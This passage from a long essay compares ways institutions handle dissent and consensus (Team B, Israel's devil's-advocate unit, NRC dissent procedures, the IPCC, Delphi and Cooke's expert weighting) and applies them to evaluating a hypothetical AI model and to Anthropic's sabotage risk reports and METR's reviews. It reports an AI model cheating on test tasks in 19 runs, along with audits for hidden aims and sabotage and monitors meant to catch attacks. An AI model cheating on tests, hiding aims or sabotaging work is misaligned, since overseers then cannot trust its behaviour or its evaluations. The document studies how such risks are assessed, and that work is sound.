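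Team B was less careful with evidence against its own view. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without using sound. Team B suggested that the navy might already have deployed one undetected. An analyst who treats both finding a weapon and failing to find it as signs of danger can never learn that he has overestimated the danger. Evaluators looking for hidden aims in a model may be tempted to reason in a similar way. A clean audit may mean that Heron is hiding an aim, but the examiner of internals has to say what result would persuade her that it isn't.

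Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, later concluded in a chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong, and that its corrections had always exaggerated the threat. For example, it had suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was about 235. Pipes's defenders can answer that his subject was Soviet intentions, which can't be checked by counting.

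Team A also did poorly. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Where both teams' estimates were too high and Team B's was higher, averaging them would have been less accurate than using Team A's alone. A panel that thought the CIA's estimates were too high would have been a better corrective, but nobody appointed one.

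When the teams met that autumn, some of the CIA's analysts were junior, and by most accounts Team B's senior members overwhelmed them. News of the exercise then leaked to the press. The Senate committee declined to judge whose estimates were right, but criticised Team B for representing only one segment of opinion. In the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, argued that hardliners had invented the concept because they would not accept the balanced judgment of professionals. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* places the episode within a longer history of changes in how the government produced its estimates. The idea of a rival estimate can survive Korb's criticism, since the mistake was to choose every rival from the same side.

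### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, partly because Israeli intelligence was convinced that they would not attack. A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, led the army to create a small unit inside military intelligence to challenge the prevailing view. Its name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

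The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing Israel's Channel 12, reported that the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of these warnings were written assessments sent to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The warnings were right about the change in Hamas, but they were much less specific than a warning of an invasion on a given morning.

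Others gave more detailed warnings. The Institute for Defense Analyses found that military intelligence had warning of a large attack and that many junior analysts and border sentries had spoken up. In July 2023, an experienced analyst wrote that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured plan for a mass invasion, and a colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary. Neither the assigned critics nor the sincere ones changed the official view.

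The unit may have been too weak to do so. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, it had shrunk to a handful of staff, and senior officials treated the belief that Hamas had not changed as beyond question. A permanent critic can also be easy to dismiss, because a busy general can assume that a unit named for arguing the opposite is issuing a warning only because that is its job.

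The army's own inquiries, published in 2025, describe how the official view survived. JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* reports that they concluded the army had not considered a large ground invasion a real threat. On the last night, intelligence officers noticed several warning signs, including Israeli SIM cards that Hamas had activated in Gaza and suspicious movements of rockets. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* says the officers found a plausible explanation for each sign, mainly that similar things had happened before without an attack. They also needed to ask how likely it was that all these explanations were true on the same night.

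Acting also carried risks. According to an investigation quoted by Israel Hayom (2026), Military Intelligence thought Hamas might be on alert because of an exercise or because it expected an Israeli attack. The general in charge of the southern front reported a decision to move cautiously. A visible response could have revealed how Israel had obtained its information. It could also have provoked a war by mistake, a worry that came mainly from the Shin Bet, the domestic security service.

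It was also unclear who had to respond to a warning about Gaza. According to Lawfare, the Shin Bet had the lead, although its main work was counterterrorism, and military intelligence had a secondary role. The Shin Bet's own inquiry later recommended giving the military responsibility for warnings of war. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) still asked how far Israel would reform the system. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset* describes a letter in which a group of reserve officers and soldiers from military intelligence alleged that superiors were still silencing dissent after the attack.

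### The nuclear regulator's formal dissents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest match to an AI safety evaluator. Its engineers judge whether complicated machines are safe enough, companies lose money when it says no, and serious accidents are rare. An employee who disagrees with a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has adopted a position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion. A directive issued by the NRC (2023) sets out how such a case proceeds:

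1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with managers. If that fails, they describe in writing the agency's position, their own view, what could happen if the agency ignores it, and possible alternatives.
2. A programme manager checks that the case qualifies and may try to settle it informally.
3. The agency forms a panel, normally of three people, with one from a list the employee provides. People who helped to form the disputed position should stay off it where possible.
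4. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the issues, investigates them and writes a report.
5. A senior manager decides and gives reasons in writing. The panel's report does not bind this manager.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners. After that they must carry out the final decision, whatever they think of it.

Few companies give a dissenter this much support. The programme manager has several of the custodian's duties, the panel has an independent duty to investigate, and anyone who rejects the argument must explain why. But the manager who decides normally heads the office that issued the disputed document. The process also begins only after the agency has taken its position, and the 2023 target for deciding on a dissent was 135 working days, or more than six months.

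The NRC (2014) reported 28 cases since 2004, with 24 decisions, but did not say how many had changed its position. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, found strong agreement among the people interviewed that the agency would keep these programmes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing and a reply. That is a decent reason to keep the programmes, but it gives the public little reason to feel safer.

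A 2017 case is an example of a thorough hearing for dissent. One of two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona had exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without that generator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC official in the region, filed two dissents arguing that the extensions broke the agency's own rules and practices.

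*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) lists the panel's 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett. Under the agency's guidance, staff were not to consider a request for more than 14 days. The owner's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service during the repair. In 2015 the agency had refused a similar request from another plant, and the panel could find no real difference between the two. Yet most of the panel concluded that the approvals were right. Management had chosen three of the panel's four members, and the fourth came from Pruett's list.

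David Lochbaum was a longtime critic of the agency. A panel can consistently hold that an approval was badly documented but safe. No accident followed, but that is weak evidence that the approval was safe, because a reactor can run for 62 days without an accident by luck. The clearer fault is that the panel reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days had ended, when its report could improve future guidance but could no longer affect how the reactor was run during that period.

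### What speaking up costs

In 2000 the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* that staff strongly believed filing a dissent would harm their careers. A later study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), gathered two decades of surveys. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, but confidence in the formal processes for dissent was much lower. About a third thought that using them hurt a person's career, and about half did not know. About 15 per cent would not use them, and 82 per cent of those gave fear of the consequences as their reason.

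The effects on the people who filed are harder to establish. The same study describes a 2010 audit that found several employees whose performance ratings fell just after they filed a non-concurrence, but the auditors could not show that filing had caused the drop. Only about five reports of reprisal seem to have reached the agency in three years, and the study's investigators could not tell whether they were counting some of them twice. The low number may mean that reprisal was rare, or that employees did not trust the people who would receive their reports.

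Surveys of dissenters have produced conflicting results. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. Filers who had left the agency, perhaps because of how it had treated them, had no chance to answer. Utility Dive later reported that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of filers felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. There were so few respondents that the NRC had blacked out the number to protect their identities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* described two employees who had raised concerns about flooding at one plant and earthquakes at another. The agency investigated both several times and never found wrongdoing, but their careers suffered.

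These numbers can't establish a rate of retaliation, and people have disputed whether OpenAI dismissed staff for raising concerns or for other reasons. But the fear of retaliation is enough to do damage. Suppose ten engineers notice a flaw and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 3 per cent. If only one engineer can notice it, the chance is 70 per cent. Evaluation teams at AI companies are closer to the second situation because they are often small and specialised.

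The NRC changed its process in March 2026, after Congress told it to match the effort it spends on each dissent to the dissent's importance for safety. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the new rules, under which the agency aims to decide a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 working days. A screening tool ranks each case by its importance for safety, and the people who handle a case work on nothing else until they finish. The agency receives about ten or fewer formal dissents a year, and its top executive says that many of them matter little for safety.

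Faster decisions could make dissent more useful. At the new speed, someone might have settled Pruett's second objection while the reactor was still running without its generator. The screening is riskier, because dissenters and managers often disagree about how serious a danger is. If the ranking relies on managers' assumptions, the cases in which those assumptions are wrong may get the least attention. Letting someone outside the responsible office do the ranking would be one safeguard. A workshop of former NRC officials and staff, convened by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), had also looked for ways to hear dissent without using disproportionate resources.

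### Four failures and their remedies

George looked for malfunctions in the whole process of advising a president. These cases suggest a shorter list of ways an organisation can arrange for dissent and still get little from it, and each remedy has its own weakness.

| Failure | Clearest case | Possible remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the dissenter becomes a ritual | Ball | The decision-maker must answer the main objections in writing | Staff may learn to write routine answers |
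| Organisers pick dissenters for their conclusion | Team B | Appoint critics from both sides of the official view | The critics may cancel each other out |
| Nobody has a duty to act on a warning | Israel | Decide in advance which precautions a warning triggers | Managers may try to stop warnings from qualifying |
| Speaking up carries a penalty | NRC | Someone outside the management chain reviews the pay and promotion of dissenters | Other staff may resent the protection |

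Fixing one of these failures can cause another. An official post protects a critic from punishment because objecting is her job, but it also makes her objections easier to treat as a ritual. Ball kept his high office until he resigned in 1966, and the Israeli unit survived for decades. A company that relies only on volunteer critics avoids the problem of ritual but leaves them exposed to punishment. It could employ standing camps and also protect anyone else who objects.

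A duty to act does not mean obeying every warning. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 100, and a unit of critics gives a warning before 80 per cent of attacks but also in 20 per cent of quiet months. After a warning, the chance of an attack that month is still about 4 per cent. That could justify sending more soldiers to the border for a fortnight, but it would not justify calling up an army. Heron's company could likewise agree to delay the launch by ten days and pay for one new test whenever any camp objects in writing. To stop the launch altogether, the camp would need a result that met a standard set in advance. The company can tolerate a fair number of false alarms because each leads only to a short delay and one test.

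Choosing critics fairly is the hardest of the four problems, because a company looking for people who hold the minority view will usually know roughly what they think before it chooses them. It can still ask them what evidence would change their minds and reject those with no answer. Team B's treatment of the missing submarine detector suggests that some of its members would have struggled to answer that question.

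### What famous cases can show

Historians write about dissenters who turned out to be right. For every ignored warning that came before a disaster, there may have been dozens that no disaster followed, and few people remember those. This is especially a problem for the Israeli case, because without the unit's full record of warnings, nobody can tell whether it saw something others missed or warned so often that it was eventually right. Success stories such as Solarium have the same problem. People study Solarium because the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but it might have ended that way even if Eisenhower had chosen a policy alone.

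The five cases are therefore not reliable evidence of how often organised dissent works. They also don't show whether seeking consensus would have done better, since nobody made the same decision twice under different rules. But one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The Israeli case shows that having a team of critics with access to its leaders does not guarantee an organisation's safety, and Team B shows that outsiders who attack an official consensus do not always make it more accurate.

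Well-documented cases can also show how something happens. The Palo Verde panel's observations and the manager's decision are public, so a reader can follow the argument from the evidence to the conclusion and see where it weakens, whether or not the reactor later had an accident.

To estimate how often dissenters are right, a researcher would have to follow every dissent from some period, regardless of its outcome. The NRC keeps a file on each closed case. Independent engineers could read those files with the outcomes removed, judge who had the better argument, and then check their judgments against later tests, accidents or rule changes.

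## Bodies that seek consensus

A government that wants to regulate AI models has to name a test and a threshold in law. When evaluations conflict, it needs someone to tell it which tests and thresholds experts trust. Several international bodies exist to turn the views of hundreds of experts into one text that governments can use.

### The case for agreement

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art". Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that experts have not agreed what those methods are. Experts also disagree about thresholds based on computing power, such as the one in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, which made developers report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some researchers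 defend such thresholds, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures. Lawmakers still have to pick a number, and without agreed advice they may adopt the one favored by the most effective lobbyist.

Outsiders also need a message they can understand without judging the science themselves. Hulme records in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that Bert Bolin, the first chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), wanted to bring order to the "chaos" he saw in public perceptions of climate science in 1988. Without an agreed statement, a legislator who heard from all five of Heron's camps might choose among them by reputation or politics.

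Companies that profit from delay can also exploit visible disagreement. If Heron's behaviour auditor and its examiner of internals argue in public, the product team can quote whichever one supports the launch, or tell regulators to wait until the experts agree.

Hulme describes a weakness in this last argument. If a body's authority rests on unanimity, its critics need only one credible dissenter to attack it. A body that publishes its disagreements from the start loses less authority when someone dissents. Courts and parliaments decide by majority, and people still accept their decisions.

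### How the climate panel agrees on a text

The IPCC, which the United Nations set up in 1988, assesses published climate research for governments. Its procedures, as IPCC (2013) sets them out, work roughly like this:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. Officers of the panel choose author teams that should cover the range of scientific views.
2. The authors write a draft, in which they must identify competing views that have significant support.
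3. Outside experts review the draft, and then experts and governments review a revised one.
4. Governments approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, while authors check that it matches the full report.
5. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without agreeing on each line.

The result is agreement on wording. If delegates cannot reach even that, under the IPCC principles the panel should explain the differing views and record them on request. Slides from ENSSER (2025), a network of European scientists, quote a further rule that lead authors must record scientifically valid views they cannot reconcile with the consensus. The rules also allow formal minority reports on the summaries, but Hulme notes that these are rare.

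Line-by-line approval gives governments a reason to stand by the text, but it also gives them a chance to weaken it. Bommasani writes that the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. That veto does not stop governments from removing true statements that embarrass them. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fuel producers succeeded in weakening the summary of the panel's latest synthesis report. AI companies would have a similar motive to weaken a joint assessment if they could approve its wording.

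The panel also has a system for grading how sure its authors are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to set a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where authors can estimate a probability, they may use words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. They should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

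A joint report on Heron could use the same scheme. "Heron can break into the simulated network" would have robust evidence and high agreement. "Heron rarely sabotages anything" might have medium evidence and low agreement, so readers would see that the camps dispute it. Because agreement raises confidence, the scheme could mislead readers if evaluators agree because they all use the same tool. Mastrandrea and colleagues reduce this danger by treating evidence as strongest when it comes from several independent lines. They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, which would let a body that seeks consensus start from separate judgments.

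### Ice sheets and the limits of consensus

In 2007 the panel's fourth report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The models could not represent the ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica sliding into the ocean much faster, so the range left out that possibility. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from more extreme ones.

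In long passages reprinted by Grist, they wrote that West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Yet the top of the new range for sea-level rise was lower than in the previous report, although recent observations had shown that the models could not fully explain the rise so far. They compared this with early forecasts of damage to the ozone layer. Nearly all the models behind those forecasts left out certain chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted. In 1985, scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which those reactions turned out to explain.

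Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that smaller groups write short reports on such dangers, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". Competing teams would be close to structured conflict, although Oppenheimer and colleagues did not propose a debate.

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in reply, accused them of "several misleading statements". The panel had disclosed the problem. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, note that the 2007 summary said larger values could not be excluded. The full report estimated that faster ice flow might add up to 17 centimetres, which would have raised the top of the range to about 76 centimetres. But the panel left this out of its totals, and a reader who took the range from the summary's table could easily miss the warning.

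It is also unclear how much consensus was to blame for this. In 2001 the panel had written that it was "now widely agreed" that a major loss of ice this century was very unlikely. If the experts sincerely believed it, they were wrong partly because they relied on the same inadequate models, and a fairer discussion might not have corrected the mistake. Still, the glaciologist John Mercer had warned of a "threat of disaster" from West Antarctica in 1978, and a separate team assigned to study that threat could have kept it under consideration.

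The fifth report, in 2013, added a caveat that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by up to several tenths of a metre more. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the report's numbers without an IPCC author to interpret them. Four treated the "likely" range as having a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, although the IPCC had meant about 66 per cent. Only one cited the caveat as a reason to consider a higher rise. Evidently, defining a word in a guidance note does not ensure that readers will use the definition.

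For its sixth report, in 2021, the IPCC calculated separate sea-level projections from different methods of modelling the ice. It put the better-supported projections in the main range and showed a wider, low-confidence range beside it in the main tables and charts. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes the new warning that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" with very high emissions.

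The authors combined the methods' ranges without averaging them. Each method gave a range with a 17 per cent chance that the true value lies below it and a 17 per cent chance that it lies above. The combined range runs from the lowest bottom to the highest top, so it widens when the methods disagree. Suppose Heron's forecaster who uses past data puts the extra yearly harm at 5 to 20 million dollars, and the one who uses theory puts it at 1 to 500 million. A joint report could print the first range as the better-supported estimate and the combined range of 1 to 500 million beside it. Neither forecaster would have to concede, and an executive would see how much depends on which of them is right. Kopp and colleagues say that researchers still need to study whether presenting disagreement this way leads to better planning.

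### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on the draft, as do companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

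Unlike the IPCC's authors, the report's writers have full discretion over the text. Governments cannot block a sentence, but they have not committed themselves to the wording either. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Bengio has final responsibility for it. The report is therefore a broad survey under one person's authority, and it does not prove that the contributors agree.

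The International AI Safety Report often deals with uncertainty by listing possibilities. For example, it states that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This is fair to people with different expectations, but a planner also needs to know how likely each possibility is. The second edition drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to provide more specific scenarios and forecasts.

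Bommasani quotes a clearer example of a split from the first edition, published in 2025. Experts broadly agreed that people should judge making AI models more open by its "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists, but they disagreed about how large that risk currently is. Such agreement helps researchers decide what to measure next. But choosing a measure can also settle part of a dispute. If everyone judged Heron by marginal risk, the capability tester, whose threshold depends on what Heron can do, would lose the argument with the forecaster before anyone looked at the evidence.

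Consensus reports also go out of date quickly. The second edition came out a year after planning began in February 2025. It said AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of 2026, agents often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Companies and regulators can use a report like this as a common starting point, but they can't use it to decide whether to release Heron next month.

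### Agreement about tests and disagreement about goals

Bommasani thinks the *International AI Safety Report* should keep to summarising evidence, and that another body should try to form a consensus. He suggests NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He proposes a permanent working group, a special track for papers that compare conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The group might start by asking which evaluations measure what they are supposed to measure, and which thresholds identify the riskiest models.

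He expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. Some think AI will replace all human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached agreement only through sustained effort. People with opposed views can also agree on something narrower, such as the need for better ways to measure AI systems. Where they are uncertain, they can agree on how to find out more, as experts did when they settled on marginal risk.

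The comparison with climate science is the weakest of these replies. Climate researchers studied one planet over decades, and accumulating observations could settle some of their arguments, but AI evaluators get a new set of models every few months. His other replies are stronger because they require less agreement. For example, Heron's auditor and examiner of internals would only have to agree on a test.

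Bommasani also argues that parallel attempts to form a consensus can be harmful because they fragment the field. That is reasonable if the aim is one public statement, but it would be bad advice for the work before that statement, because a conclusion is more believable when a second group reaches it from different evidence.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume they share a goal. Their main example is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports they cite, its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two people could both support "building AGI safely"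 and have very different systems in mind.

They recommend pluralism, which means pursuing many specific goals by many routes and dividing computing power more evenly among them. They rely partly on Hong and Page's simulation of mixed groups, but Thompson's criticism makes it weak support. Kitcher's argument for dividing scientific work supports pluralism better, because it doesn't require diverse groups to outperform more able ones.

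The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Bommasani wants agreement on technical questions, such as whether a test is valid, and leaves broader political choices to others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to assuming agreement about what AI research is for, but they accept that collective action on a problem such as climate change may need a strong consensus. Setting a threshold for releasing models involves both a technical question, whether a test measures hacking ability, and a question of values, how much extra hacking the public should tolerate. A joint committee that answers both with one statement, such as "the risk is acceptable", creates the illusion of agreement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. The committee could expose that illusion in a few minutes by asking each member to write down a probability of harm and the highest probability they would accept.

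### Delphi

People can also combine their views without debating or agreeing. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method for this in the 1950s. Participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds, and between rounds an organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons. After the last round, the organiser takes the median or average of the answers.

Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to win by rank and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The review by Gene Rowe and George Wright that favoured Delphi over simple averages also compared it with ordinary discussion groups. Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, and two found no clear difference. But many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, and Sniezek's sales forecasters gained only slightly from Delphi.

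Delphi estimates also tend to converge whether or not they are right. In an early RAND exercise, experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at first and only about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody could check the answer. If Heron's camps converge similarly, the custodian should keep their original estimates and ask what new information led the camps to change them.

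### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi normally counts every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to people who have shown that they know how much they know:

1. The organiser prepares "seed" questions, usually ten or more, whose answers she knows or will soon learn but the experts do not.
2. For every question, each expert gives a low, middle and high value. The expert should think there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the high one.
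3. The organiser counts how often the true answers to the seed questions fell in each interval. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
4. She also scores how narrow each expert's ranges are, since a very wide range can be correct and useless.
5. She multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually drops those with poor calibration, and combines the remaining experts' answers to the real questions.

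Suppose two evaluators answer 20 seed questions. The truth should fall outside each evaluator's low-to-high range about twice. It falls outside 4 times for the first evaluator and 8 times for the second, with errors evenly split between too high and too low. Their calibration scores are about 0.62 and 0.006, so if their ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 100 times the weight of the second. With only 10 questions and the same error rates, the scores are 0.83 and 0.10, and the first gets about 8 times the weight, so shorter tests separate good judges from bad ones much less clearly.

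In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method. They set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance did better than equal weighting in 26 of them, on a measure that combined calibration and narrowness. The performance-weighted answers were much narrower but somewhat less calibrated, which is a bad trade-off if the main worry is a rare disaster at the edge of the range. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, on 14 studies, found no significant advantage. The evidence modestly favours Cooke's method, mostly for people who need precise estimates.

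Climate scientists have already used Cooke's method on the problem that divided the IPCC. One of the low-confidence projections in the sixth report drew on a study that used it to combine the judgments of 22 ice-sheet specialists. The specialists could be scored on questions about ice, which is close to what they were then asked to predict.

### Whether AI evaluators have enough scored questions

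AI evaluators could write enough seed questions about things they can measure soon. Before the next tests on Heron, the custodian could ask every camp how many of 100 attacks by outside hackers the monitor will catch, how many acts of sabotage will appear once researchers suppress the test signal, and how often Heron will break into a harder network. Answering twenty such questions might take a few weeks, and the results would be useful in their own right.

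Older material is less suitable. Many of the answered questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament were not about AI, and AuditBench has only 14 different planted behaviours. Blind audits also mostly test whether a fault is present, while Cooke's standard method needs numerical answers. Organisers could instead score the probabilities that auditors give, but that would be a different method and would itself need testing.

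Evaluators do not have enough scored questions to weight experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, and writing more short-term questions will not solve the problem. Accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not track people's views of long-term risk, so weights based on short-term questions would be unlikely to favour either the worried or the sceptical. Nobody has shown that such weights would make the combined forecast more accurate. Heron's custodian could reasonably use Cooke's weights to estimate how many attacks will get past the monitor in its first month. To estimate the chance that Heron causes a disaster, she would do better to collect estimates by Delphi, give them equal weight and show the executive the whole range.

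## How AI companies and outside evaluators handle disagreement

A company has to make decisions about a model long before anyone can measure how well its evaluators predict rare disasters. In the meantime, it can record who disagreed and why. Since 2025, Anthropic has published several of its own arguments about risk, and reviewers have published their criticisms of them, so readers can trace some objections from an early draft to the final text.

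### Anthropic's pilot risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, released in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's rules did not yet require such a report, and the company wrote this one for practice.

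Two groups checked it. Inside the company, the Alignment Stress-Testing team acted as a second line of defence. The writers of the report were the first line, and the team's job was to look for weaknesses in their case. Outside the company, METR did the same with less access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the outside review went:

1. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, including the passages it planned to keep secret. Shortly afterwards it also shared the internal team's draft review.
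2. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked for more detail on five points.
3. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR managed only one interview before it published.
4. Anthropic revised the report in response to criticism, and METR revised its review.
5. METR assessed the version of 26 October. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information and made no changes.

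METR graded its objections by their effect on the report's conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue raised real uncertainty about one of the claims without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, the published version lists 9 and 3, and neither lists any critical issues. Since some of the final 12 issues were new, more than 11 of the original 23 are not in the published version.

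In one exchange, METR's follow-up questions led to a correction without either side having to win an argument. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report.

METR's main remaining objection was that Anthropic was too confident in what its tests could reveal about the model's inclinations. METR also thought Anthropic gave too much weight to blind audits with planted faults, because those faults had been broad, common and easy to trigger. Treutlein and colleagues' later audit does not resolve this objection either, because it planted open saboteurs. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm.

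The internal reviewers also endorsed the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism and thought more discussion could have settled some of the disputes, but they preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. The three groups agreed about the level of risk but disagreed about how well the report supported it. Each wrote its own text, so they never needed to agree on wording. A joint statement would probably have left out the three significant issues while keeping the conclusion.

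The two endorsements are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, because METR saw the internal review early on and depended on Anthropic for most of its evidence. For example, it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The review also came months after Anthropic had released the model, too late to affect the release. But Bowman and colleagues report that the exercise led them to change their training practices and substantially revise their account of how a model might do harm.

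### The 2026 reviews

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, followed a similar procedure and produced stronger criticism. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026 and asked more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic its criticisms on 25 February and assessed a revised report in early March. The revision removed two significant and six minor issues. Six significant issues remained, twice as many as in the final review of 2025.

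METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its first main objection concerned the evidence about the model's behaviour. METR had seen Opus 4.6 cheat on test tasks in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models the same way. It also suspected that Anthropic's assessment had missed other misbehaviour.

The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers to no after someone followed up with them, so in the final results none of the 16 thought it could happen.

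METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on those five people. The five may have misread the question, in which case asking them again was sensible. But people who said no could have misread it too, and following up only on the worrying answers corrects mistakes in one direction. Anthropic could have sent the same follow-up to everyone and published both sets of answers. Instead, the report made an initial split of 11 to 5 look unanimous.

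METR also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence about the model, but it did not exist before the release, so METR's agreement in March does not indicate that it would have approved the release in February.

In a separate risk report that February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but said it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support inadequate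 after Anthropic prepared changes. METR published both versions of its review and told readers to rely on the original, which kept the first objections visible, much as George had wanted a president to hear the losing arguments.

The disagreement became more serious in August, when Anthropic's public report said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a true figure above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

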